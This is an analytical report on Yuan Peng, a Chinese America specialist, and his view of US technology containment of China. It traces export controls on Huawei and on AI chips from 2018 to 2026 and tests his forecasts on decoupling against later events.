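# Yuan Peng on US technology containment, decoupling and export controls against China

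## Yuan Peng and the US restrictions he wrote about

Yuan Peng (袁鹏) is a Chinese specialist on the United States. He led the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) when Washington began to cut Chinese companies off from advanced American technology. CICIR is a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Yuan describes the US effort as containment (*ezhi*), a policy of holding back a rival's growth in power. US officials reject the word and say the measures protect national security. Commentators in both countries also speak of decoupling, which means deliberately cutting economic or technological ties.

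The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit on whose board Yuan once sat, gives his birth year as 1963 in its profile *Dr. Peng Yuan*. David Ownby, a historian who translates Chinese intellectuals into English, gives 1967 in his introduction to Yuan's *Political Gamesmanship and American Chaos* (2020). Yuan received a doctorate in world history from Northeast Normal University in 1997, then was a visiting scholar at two American think tanks, the Atlantic Council (1999–2000) and the Brookings Institution (2003–2004). At CICIR he directed the Institute of American Studies and became vice president, then president. His books include a 2003 study of American think tanks and their attitudes toward China, and *From Westphalia to a New World Order* (2016).

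The 2016 book brought wide attention to an idea Yuan had been writing about since the 2008 financial crisis, that the world is going through "great changes unseen in a century", a historic shift in power and order. Xi Jinping later made the phrase part of official foreign policy language. Yuan restated the idea in *新冠疫情与百年变局* (2020), an essay whose English abstract is titled "The COVID-19 Pandemic and Major Changes Unseen in Centuries". He argues that international orders have usually come out of great wars: the Westphalian system after the Thirty Years' War, the Versailles–Washington system after the First World War, and the Yalta system after the Second. He compares the pandemic's force to that of a world war. In his view, the "great changes" consist of the present condition, in which the old order can no longer hold and nobody has yet built a new one. He treats American technology restrictions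 as one part of this larger shift.

It is unclear exactly when Yuan became president of CICIR. *Yuan Peng*, a contributor page at the Indian think tank Gateway House, lists him as vice president at the time of a July 2018 interview, and his May 2020 byline gives his title as president. In February 2023 a media report said he was a vice minister at the Ministry of State Security, under the new name Yuan Yikun (袁亦鲲). Six months later the Global Taiwan Institute's *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis* still described the appointment as not independently verified, though *The New York Times* repeated it without reservation that December. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence against the appointment, since Chinese intelligence bodies do not normally announce such moves. The move would also have precedents, since two earlier CICIR presidents, Geng Huichang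 and Lu Zhongwei, went on to senior posts at the ministry, Geng as minister. By July 2023 CICIR's website listed a new president, Yang Mingjie.

### CICIR and its ministry

CICIR belongs to an intelligence service, but like a Western think tank it publishes journals, receives foreign scholars and sends its own abroad. The Global Taiwan Institute calls it one of the ministry's "white gloves", meaning an outwardly respectable body through which the ministry can deal with outsiders. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, writing in China Leadership Monitor in February 2025, describes it as affiliated with the ministry. CICIR's staff study the whole world, but an older survey of its publications by the CIA's Open Source Center found that the United States and US–China relations were its main focus.

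Yuan had decades of contact with American scholars, reads English fluently and ran an institute that informs the Chinese leadership, so his account of Washington carries more weight than an ordinary newspaper commentary. But he could not publish whatever he liked. Ownby notes that in the June 2020 interview Yuan condemned American racism at length, while neither he nor his interviewer mentioned racism in China or the situation in Xinjiang. Ownby's explanation is "Because they can't." He remarks that in the longer essay Yuan speaks to power in the only way open to a Chinese establishment intellectual, by supplying arguments that fill out the leaders' slogans.

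Passages where Yuan repeats the official line are therefore poor evidence of his private judgment, and those where he qualifies it deserve more attention. In the 2020 essay he calls China large but not yet strong, and he warns that some African and Latin American governments had grown resentful toward Beijing during the pandemic, which he says China had not faced in decades. A writer who only wanted to please would have had little reason to include either remark. Yuan also knew that CICIR's published work reaches foreign governments, so a text of his may be partly a message to Washington.

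### The overall national security concept

Yuan is often mentioned alongside Xi's overall national security concept (also translated as "holistic" or "comprehensive"), which holds that security covers the economy, technology and society as well as defence. China's State Council Information Office set out the doctrine at length in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). The doctrine puts political security first, which in practice means the position of the Communist Party, and names the security of the people as its purpose. It also demands the Party's absolute leadership over all security work. One chapter of the white paper covers balancing development and security, and another passage extends the doctrine to emerging fields. On this view, a company's supply of chips is a security matter in the same sense as a border or a pipeline. Yuan's own formula of "secure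 development" applies the pairing of development and security to economic growth.

Accounts differ on Yuan's part in the concept. Some, citing *The Idea of China*, a 2024 book from the European Council on Foreign Relations, say that he developed it while president of CICIR. *The New York Times* called him a champion of the concept but attributed it to Xi. The dates favour attributing it to Xi. According to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, Xi established the National Security Commission, which puts the doctrine into practice, in November 2013 and has chaired it since its first meeting in April 2014. Xi presented the concept at that meeting, at least four years before Yuan became president of CICIR. Yuan therefore cannot have originated it in that role, though he may well have contributed advice earlier as a senior analyst, and he certainly helped to elaborate the doctrine later.

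### What Washington did, 2018 to 2022

American interest in loosening technology ties with China dates from the mid-2010s. Jon Bateman, in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), traces it from Barack Obama's second term through Donald Trump, who acted on it, to Joe Biden, who largely kept Trump's approach. The tools include export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad), investment restrictions, visa bans, financial sanctions and criminal prosecutions. People often call all of these "sanctions" or "blacklists", and Bateman objects that this lumps together separate legal powers with different effects. The restrictions on SenseTime, an AI company, do not overlap with those on Hytera, a radio maker. Huawei, the telecoms equipment and smartphone company, faced nearly all the measures imposed on the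 other two, and others that applied to it alone.

Huawei's troubles became an international dispute in December 2018, when Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, the company's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese state media triumphant on Huawei exec's return* (2021), she was charged with trying to conceal business dealings with Iran from the bank HSBC, in breach of US sanctions. China soon detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Meng's criminal case placed no restrictions on technology, but Chinese commentators came to treat it as part of the wider campaign against Huawei.

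In May 2019, the US Commerce Department gave that campaign legal force by putting Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell US technology without a licence. The listing places the legal restriction on sellers rather than on Huawei. An American firm that wants to ship a processor or software to a listed company must first apply to the department, which announced that it would by default refuse applications to supply Huawei. Huawei lost ready access to American components, and its new phones lost Google's apps. The department issued temporary licences so that customers could keep existing Huawei networks and handsets running.

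The restrictions did not stop Huawei from getting its most advanced chips, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made in Taiwan. US export rules generally applied to a foreign-made product shipped to China only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of its value, and a finished chip from Taiwan fell well short of that. TSMC therefore continued to supply Huawei lawfully.

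The Commerce Department closed this loophole in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no American parts. HiSilicon designed its chips with American software, and TSMC etched and inspected the wafers with American machines for which it had no adequate substitute. Under the version of the rule issued on 15 May 2020, TSMC needed a US licence to deliver Huawei any chip made to Huawei's design with such tools, even if the chip never passed through the United States. Chips already in production could still ship until mid-September.

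Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies until August 2020, when the department extended the rule to any chip made with the listed American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping in September, and Huawei fell back on its stockpile. In November it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which could no longer get the chips it needed as part of Huawei. The restrictions could reach this far because almost no advanced chip factory anywhere could run without American equipment.

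Meng returned to China on 24 September 2021. *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reports that she had made an agreement with the US Justice Department under which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the defendant meets the agreed conditions. Hong Kong Free Press reported that Chinese state media celebrated her return but said little about the release of the two Canadians at almost the same time. Huawei stayed on the Entity List, and the chip rule stayed in force. Yuan read the release as a result of Chinese struggle, not as a sign of a new American strategy.

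On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its controls from listed Chinese companies to China as a whole. The new rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for training AI systems, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and applied the foreign direct product rule to such chips wherever they were made. They also restricted the sale of machines to Chinese plants making advanced chips, with a threshold for processors at what the industry calls 14 or 16 nanometres. American citizens and residents now needed a licence to help those plants at all. Under the earlier measures, a Chinese firm that Washington had not listed could buy most of what it wanted, but now even an unlisted firm with no record of wrongdoing faced the same restrictions as any other on the most advanced chips and the means to make them.

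### What he wrote, and what survives

Yuan published a good deal over his career, including some 25 essays that Ownby counts on one Chinese website. Very little of his accessible writing deals with technology, but four texts are relevant to this report.

The fullest of these texts is Yuan's May 2020 essay, published in CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, for specialists and officials. The complete Chinese text is available. Its seven parts cover the international order, the world economy, relations among the great powers, the geography of power, globalisation, the contest of systems and technologies, and China's relations with the world. The most direct discussion of technology is a single paragraph at the end of the sixth part. Yuan puts American deaths from Covid-19 at nearly 100,000, which dates the essay's final form to about the second half of May 2020, when Washington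 was rewriting the foreign direct product rule. He does not mention that rule, the Entity List or Huawei.

CN West, a Chinese news site, then published an interview with Yuan for the general public on 2 June 2020, which Ownby has translated in full. Most of it concerns the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the American response to the pandemic and five "social contradictions" that Yuan sees in American life (race, class, generation, region and gender). One paragraph discusses US strategy toward China, and its key sentences match the journal essay almost word for word. The two texts are therefore effectively one statement of his view, made to different readers within a few weeks.

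The third text is an interview with the business news site Sina Finance, dated 21 October. It is the only one of the four known to discuss Meng's return. That reference, along with one to the new AUKUS pact among Australia, Britain and the United States, shows that the interview dates from 2021. It is accessible only through an English summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre on China. The summary joins long quotations in rough translation and omits the interviewer's questions. The general argument is clear enough, but the exact wording is not very reliable.

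The fourth is a contribution to an international strategy assessment published in early 2022. Only a few sentences of it are readily accessible, as quotations in *The New York Times*. In them, Yuan writes that the United States will lose control of the changing world if it cannot keep up, and that later generations may conclude that its biggest strategic mistake was choosing China as an enemy. He does not mention technology in the quoted sentences.

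This list excludes the work of Yuan Nansheng, who is easily confused with Yuan Peng. Yuan Nansheng is a former consul general in San Francisco who became vice president of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. In September 2020, he also wrote that US policy would shift to containment after the pandemic, and he judged decoupling unlikely but impossible to rule out, according to a CCAS digest (2020).

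All four of Yuan Peng's texts predate the chip controls of October 2022, the broadest of the measures described above. He has written or said little publicly under either name since early 2023, and no accessible essay or interview gives his view of those controls or of anything Washington has done since.

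## Why he sees containment as a lasting US strategy

Yuan predicted in 2020 that the United States would keep containing China whichever party won that year's election. Washington has changed its policy on chip sales several times since it imposed China-wide controls in October 2022, so there is now considerable evidence for testing his prediction.

### The argument of 2020

In the May 2020 essay, Yuan starts from American decline and compares the United States to Britain after the First World War, which could no longer uphold the world order but did not want to stop leading it. The United States was then rising but not yet strong enough to take Britain's place. Yuan thinks the United States is now too weak to lead but strong enough to keep anyone else from replacing it. He therefore expected its policy toward China to grow harsher as its influence shrank. The comparison supports only half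 of this argument, because Britain clung to its position but did not try to contain the United States. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted an American battle fleet as large as its own.

Yuan then argues that US strategy had changed before the pandemic. For decades Washington had pursued engagement, drawing China into trade and international institutions. He admits that some of the hostility of early 2020 was accidental, since the two countries' outbreaks peaked at different times and their officials traded insults, but he attributes most of it to an earlier decision in Washington to treat China as its main strategic rival and to use the "whole government" against it. He does not explain why this should make the policy durable. A likely reason is that a policy carried out by several departments, with staff, laws and supporters in Congress behind it, is harder to reverse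 than a tariff, which a president can lift in a day.

Yuan gives two motives for the change: the shift of power that comes with China's rise, and the challenge that China's development model poses to Western liberal democracy. He gives more weight to the second in both the essay and the June interview. His evidence is the trade war that began in 2018, in which American negotiators complained about subsidies to state-owned firms and about Made in China 2025, a state plan to build up advanced industries. He concludes that trade was never the real object. If he is right, Chinese purchases of American goods cannot resolve the dispute, because Washington objects to the way China is governed. He thought the "phase one" trade deal of January 2020 should have given both sides a pause, but the pandemic prevented that.

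The same evidence fits a simpler explanation, because American pressure on a technological rival does not need an ideological motive. Foreign competitors complain about a country's subsidies whatever its politics. In the 1980s the United States pressed Japan, a democracy and an ally, into an agreement on semiconductors and then put tariffs on Japanese electronics, although it never banned Japan from buying American chips.

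Yuan's last argument concerns US elections. He writes that Trump needed someone to blame for the pandemic and that Biden's campaign had to compete with him to look tougher on China. In the June interview he added that part of the American elite wanted a foreign enemy so that the two parties would fight each other less. He concluded that the rivalry would harden and that the election result would not fundamentally change it. He took a similar line in January 2021, after Biden had won. According to CCAS's *The United States is sick, China stabilises the world and changes*, he said that Trump's 75 million votes showed a "deeper force" behind the defeated president.

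### Meng's release and the 2021 interview

By the autumn of 2021, US-China relations had improved a little. Biden and Xi had spoken again, the two governments were cooperating on climate change, and Meng Wanzhou was back in China. According to CCAS's summary of the October interview with Sina Finance, Yuan explained why he did not expect the improvement to last.

Yuan said Washington worries less about China's economic growth than about the technological and military strength behind it and the political system that made it possible. Some Americans had predicted that China could keep rising only if it adopted Western institutions, but it had risen without them. Yuan does not draw the connection to export controls himself, but if Washington fears technology with military uses, it has reason to keep its chip controls however much China buys. A better trade balance might be enough if its main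 fear were China's output.

He also argued from history that two countries so unlike each other had always needed something outside the relationship to hold it together. During the Cold War it was the Soviet threat, then trade, then the fight against terrorism after 2001. In his view, none of these holds the relationship together any more. He pointed to the hurried American withdrawal from Afghanistan, where he thought Washington had accepted a loss of face to turn its attention to China.

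Yuan credited Meng's return to a sustained struggle by the Communist Party, the government and the Chinese people. He called the result good but denied that it meant a major change in US strategy, since Washington had formed the AUKUS pact at about the same time. He said that periods of easing and tension would both be normal in a protracted contest, and that the current easing was partial and intermittent. Chinese pressure probably played some part in Meng's release, since the two Canadians returned home at almost the same time, but Yuan's account is incomplete because she also had to reach an agreement with American prosecutors. He was right about the limits of the thaw, at least on technology, because Huawei remained under the same restrictions.

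Other Chinese specialists read the moment similarly. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who had directed American studies at CICIR, wrote in *China-U.S. Detente* (2021) that the easing was a tactical adjustment within a relationship now defined by competition, and that nobody knew how long it would last. He guessed that the better mood would hold until the autumn of 2022 at most, which is when Washington imposed the chip controls. But he put less weight on struggle, noting that many Chinese believed Beijing's firmness had produced the thaw, while many Americans believed events were following Washington's own plan.

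In a December 2021 paper for Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, Zhao Minghao forecast a "strategic stalemate" of 10 to 15 years. He expected the United States to tighten its technology controls and pursue selective decoupling whichever party governed. ChinaTalk's *China's Top US-China Experts' Hottakes on the Relationship*, an account of a gathering of leading Chinese specialists in early 2022, reports broad agreement that relations had stopped deteriorating and reached such a stalemate. Yuan's view was close to this consensus. Their agreement adds little independent support for his view, since the specialists read the same documents and worked under the same political limits.

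### Two rival readings

US officials deny that they are containing China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech at Brookings in April 2023 that the chip controls were tailored measures on a narrow range of technology, not the technology blockade that Beijing described. Officials argue that Washington must stop a potential enemy from buying the most powerful chips, which can help design weapons, break codes and train military AI, while leaving ordinary trade alone. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, it said it was restricting chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023).

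Some evidence supports this reading. The controls apply only above set performance levels, so they don't cover most of the semiconductors China imports. When Washington allowed some stronger chips to go to China in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, said that the rules should change with technology while still protecting national security. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that he also expected the sales to strengthen American technology. His argument suggests that Washington is not set on holding China back regardless of the consequences.

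However, the aim of the controls is broader than the range of goods they cover. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The controls also depend largely on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile laboratory both need permission for the same processor. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the series of rules as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for military and civilian AI. Yuan's word, containment, therefore fits the controls on AI chips, though it fits the rest of US–China trade much less well.

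Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees that the US has tried to contain China but thinks Washington is losing faith in the strategy. He said this in an interview with *World Affairs*, a magazine from the Chinese foreign ministry's publishing house. The interview appeared in English as Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026). Wu's main evidence is the tariff war of 2025. Trump expected tariffs alone to make China back down, Wu says, but in April the US could not bear the escalation for even two weeks. China then restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Washington learned that the country with the larger trade surplus is not always the more vulnerable one, because losing one irreplaceable material can stop a production line.

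Wu argues that more Americans now see that they can neither crush China nor hold it down, so long-term coexistence is the only choice. He notes that the latest US National Security Strategy avoids calling China the "primary strategic competitor". This is a better challenge to Yuan than the official denial, because Wu agrees with him on so much. Wu also thinks that the change in American strategy crosses party lines and has deeper causes than Trump, and he expects competition to be long-term and to focus more on technology. They disagree about whether a policy that keeps failing will continue. But Wu's main point is conditional, since he says the shift will matter enormously *if* the new judgment becomes a consensus in the United States.

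### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Biden's record supports Yuan's forecast about the 2020 election. His administration kept the restrictions on Huawei, imposed the China-wide chip controls of October 2022 and closed gaps in them a year later. From November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences for advanced chips. In December 2024 the administration widened the controls again, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. Shortly before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

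Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened export controls. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay below the earlier limits, and in July it agreed to grant them. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In September it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Trump and Xi then agreed a trade truce in South Korea, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended its minerals ban in the same month.

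The largest concession on chips came in January 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, and chips of similar or lower capability. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau promised to consider each application on its merits. One condition was that sales of a chip to China stay within half of its US sales volume. In May, however, the bureau reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were located.

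Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department moved to curb this on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed said it complied with US export rules. Huang had been the most influential American advocate of selling chips to China, and a former Commerce official told Reuters that opinion had shifted toward tighter controls because of the scandal, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

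The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's computing capacity. The January policy covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so roughly 570 of the most powerful chips it covers would reach the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also require a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

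The rule also loosens some controls. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, on the ground that they pose less of a security threat, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not include a reversal of the January policy, so an American exporter can apparently still apply to sell an H200 to China and get an individual decision, while more powerful chips face a presumption of refusal.

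Neither autumn summit settled any of this. In Washington in September, the two sides extended the truce by only two months and left technology restrictions for later talks (ChinaTechNews.com, *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders were visibly friendly, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures.

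Beijing then held back and, on 24 November, extended its suspension of the minerals ban in line with other parts of the truce, which run until 10 January 2027. Zhao Minghao, then at Fudan, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Trump had meanwhile lobbied successfully for Huang's return to Nvidia. PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that on 30 November his administration warned American companies that Chinese measures were making it riskier to comply with US law.

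So far, events have supported Yuan's view on AI chips and Wu's on most other things. China's hold over rare earths and other minerals led Washington to lower tariffs and suspend the ownership rule, but it did not stop Washington from imposing the November controls during a truce and just before a summit. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward wider controls since 2022, with interruptions. Yuan had described much the same pattern a year before those controls began.

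### Whether the claim could fail

Yuan's prediction about the 2020 election would have been wrong if Biden had taken Huawei off the Entity List or let the foreign direct product rule lapse. His 2021 version is much harder to disprove. If easing and tension are both normal in a long contest, then the approval of H200 sales was a phase of easing and the November rule a phase of tension. Five years of relaxation could also count as a phase, because he never said how long one might last.

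Zhao's forecast is easier to disprove because it gives dates. If Washington has dropped most of its technology controls by the early 2030s without a major crisis, he will have been wrong. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also describe a long and comprehensive stalemate, but think it could end in greater stability or in confrontation, depending largely on what the two governments choose. Their view allows for a change in American policy that would be hard to recognise under Yuan's account.

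Parts of Yuan's argument can be wrong even if the whole is hard to refute. He relied on Washington's naming of China as its main rival, and by Wu's account the National Security Strategy no longer does so. He also described the whole US government as working together, but its agencies have disagreed. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. The department in turn let it be known that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new chip rule. Trump said that some of his officials wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted a "blowup", and he called both views acceptable. This looks more like an ongoing dispute than a settled strategy, although the side that wanted tighter controls prevailed this time.

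Recent events support the ideological motive least. Wu describes Trump's policy in Asia as a search for economic returns, with little interest in ideology. If Washington had restricted chips mainly to defend liberal democracy, it should have loosened its controls as that interest faded, but it has just extended them. Fear of China's technological and military power better explains the extension, and in 2021 Yuan ranked that fear above concern about GDP.

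Containment could also last for a reason Yuan does not discuss, even if few people in Washington planned it. Da Wei warned in 2021 that the thaw would not last if each government simply followed its own logic. If Beijing treats every concession as a pause, it will use the time to stock up and build substitutes, and American officials will then cite this as grounds for new controls. The clearest evidence against Yuan would be if one president lifted the licence requirement for advanced chips and a successor from the other party did not restore it.

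## How far he expects technological decoupling to go

Yuan expects American containment to last. In the May 2020 essay he forecasts that Washington will speed up technological decoupling and shut China out of new economic groupings, but he also says that China and the United States cannot decouple completely.

### Two economic circles

Yuan writes that the United States will leave old international groups and build new "small circles" that in practice exclude China. He expects them in finance, trade, technology, supply chains and international organisations. He thinks China will respond by strengthening ties with its neighbours and with the countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The world may then form two economic circles, one around each power. The two centres will still cooperate while they compete, unlike the Cold War camps, and no other country will be able to rely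 entirely on one of them. South Korea, for example, depends on the United States for its defence and sells many of its memory chips to China.

The two forecasts fit together if decoupling is selective, with Washington cutting the ties it considers dangerous and leaving most others alone. This is an inference, since Yuan does not use the word "selective" and his list of fields includes trade as a whole. But technology is the only field in which he says the United States will speed up decoupling. He says that decoupling in general and plans to bring factories home are easier to talk about than to carry out, and that history will punish them. In the June interview he criticises both as a narrow answer to shortages of medical supplies. Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon made the distinction explicit, putting "targeted decoupling of supply chains" among their top ten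 global risks for 2022, as Yaling Jiang of the *South China Morning Post* reported.

Yuan does not say how much trade would survive or when the circles would form. The only time frame he gives is three to five years, during which he expects a disorderly world with "no poles". Almost any outcome between free trade and a full embargo would therefore fit his forecast. His reasons for it are easier to test.

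### Why he expected no Cold War blocs

Yuan gives four reasons why the rivalry will not produce opposing blocs. Chinese and American interests are so entangled that neither country could withstand a long confrontation. The Western alliance is weaker than it was, and Europe and the United States differ on China. China's ties with Russia are solid, so Washington cannot recruit Moscow against Beijing. Japan and India want to stay on good terms with both sides and benefit from both. But he adds that the United States, Europe and Japan share an interest in restraining China, and that the basic transatlantic alliance will not change soon.

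The claim about Russia has held up, since Moscow came to depend much more on Chinese goods after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But it is an odd argument against blocs, because a close partnership between China and Russia keeps Russia out of an American camp but could just as well be the core of a rival one. The partnership has also damaged China's relations with Europe, which Yuan described in 2020 as the best in history. India has behaved much as he expected, working with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad while buying large amounts of Russian oil after 2022.

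Yuan's view of the Western alliance has held up worst, and it failed on technology. He had some grounds for it in 2020. *Seizing Core Technologies* (Segal 2019) describes how Washington pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks and threatened to stop sharing intelligence with those that refused. Germany and Britain suggested they could manage the risk, while Saudi Arabia, Iceland and others signed contracts with Huawei anyway. But in July 2020, two months after Yuan's essay, Britain barred its operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government cited the new American chip rule, which made Huawei's future supplies uncertain.

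Chipmaking equipment was a harder test because the allies had to give up their own sales. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese firms make many of the other machines chip plants need. If these suppliers had kept selling freely after October 2022, Chinese plants could have replaced some of the American tools that Washington had just denied them.

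Xu Ning (2023), in *脱钩还是牵制* ("Decoupling or Leverage"), a report for Voice of America, described the three governments' talks in January 2023. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Xu that toolmakers in allied countries did not fully support Washington and that the details would take time. Japan still began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September for the more advanced of ASML's older, deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch had withheld extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from China since 2019, also under American pressure, so Yuan could have seen an early sign of allied controls when he wrote.

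These controls count against two of his reasons, because Japan joined them instead of hedging, but less against his conclusion. Chinese plants kept buying the older machines that remained legal, and ASML still made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China. The allies blocked a narrow range of technology and kept trading in the rest, which is roughly what selective decoupling would look like.

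Other Chinese analysts noticed the role of allies sooner. Wang, then director of American studies at Yuan's institute, wrote *Understanding China's Strategy towards the United States* at the start of Biden's term. According to a summary published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the article describes an American shift from direct struggle with China towards managing alliances and competing for third countries. Shandong University's *中美全面竞争下的半导体竞争* (2021), a report on the semiconductor rivalry, argues that Biden rejected all-round decoupling but was building "no-China" supply chains with allies and trying to create two separate markets.

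A dispute in 2025 showed why it is hard for a third country to choose sides. In September, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports of the cheap, simple chips that Nexperia packages in China, and carmakers in several countries ran short because they could not replace them quickly. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

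### The comparison with an arms race

Yuan writes that the contest over advanced technology is like the arms race of the Cold War and will be a central issue in international politics for some time. Four months earlier, in the same journal, his CICIR colleague Li Zheng wrote that China's lead in 5G had given the United States a "small-scale Sputnik shock", according to *Mind the Gap* (Hoyle 2021), a study of Chinese academic writing on decoupling. Li thought the result might be separate international standards for basic technologies.

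The comparison conveys how important chips and AI have become. By 2026 both were regular subjects at meetings between Trump and Xi, and *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) lists a proposed AI protocol, which recalls Cold War arms control talks, among the results of their May summit. But the comparison describes the contest less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not buy missiles from each other, whereas Chinese chip plants run on foreign machines and Nvidia wants Chinese customers. The closer Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western governments agreed to withhold strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Withholding goods in this way requires allies, so Yuan's expectation of an intense technology contest is in tension with his low opinion of the Western alliance.

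Views also differ on how far technical systems can split. BiMBA, a business school at Peking University, reports a Professor Yao's view that leading companies draft technology standards and that the United States cannot exclude China from the process. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted in 2018 that the internet would divide into a Chinese-led and an American-led part. In his foreword to the 2022 Carnegie Endowment report, he judged this "halfway true", while supply chains still linked the two countries.

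Yuan expected Washington to attack China over "technology ethics" and "digital surveillance" while cutting technological ties, and he said the process was already under way. In October 2019 the Commerce Department had put SenseTime, the camera maker Hikvision and other companies on the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime on similar grounds.

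He presents the criticism as a reaction to Chinese success. Just before discussing it, he credits China's control of Covid-19 partly to big data, tracking systems and health codes (phone-based passes that decided who could travel). He thinks Western governments would struggle to adopt such tools because of elections and an absolute view of freedom. He does not consider whether the critics might be right about the danger. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from protesting over frozen savings, and the city later punished five officials for it.

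### His record on chips and AI

None of Yuan's accessible work gives a view on semiconductors or AI by name. The 2020 essay mentions big data, electronic payments and Made in China 2025, but otherwise refers only to high technology in general. He discusses neither chips nor AI in the June 2020 interview, and in the October 2021 interview, as CCAS summarises it, he speaks only of "science and technology". The quoted sentences from 2022 do not mention technology.

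His institute has said much more. Segal quotes Li Zheng as saying in 2019 that the United States saw technology as the "last barrier" against China's challenge and wanted to curb the rise of its whole technology industry. In *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), Li Yan (2024), of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, separates how AI affects national security from how to protect that security in practice, and treats the second as a matter of building capacity. In 2021, while Yuan was president, CICIR began publishing a series of books on the overall national security concept, with volumes on subjects such as geography, history and biosecurity. The books list the institute as author. They are good evidence of what CICIR wanted officials and the public to read, but weak evidence of what Yuan thought about a particular technology.

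### Other Chinese forecasts

Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, was far more specific in *The New Cold War*, an interview published on 28 April 2020 (Yao, 2020). He said that Huawei and the AI chip company Cambricon designed world-class chips but that China was poor at making them. It lacked lithography machines, and too many of its chips came out faulty, which would take long trial and error to fix. He expected Western countries to coordinate a little more on security-related goods. He did not think the United States would cut China off, because American companies would lose a huge market and China could withhold the rare earths needed for advanced munitions.

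Yao identified the bottlenecks correctly, and China did use rare earths as a weapon in 2025. But he was also reassured that Washington kept postponing its limits on chips, and less than three weeks later Washington issued the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. Yuan's forecast of faster technological decoupling was more accurate on this point, although he did not say where the pressure would fall.

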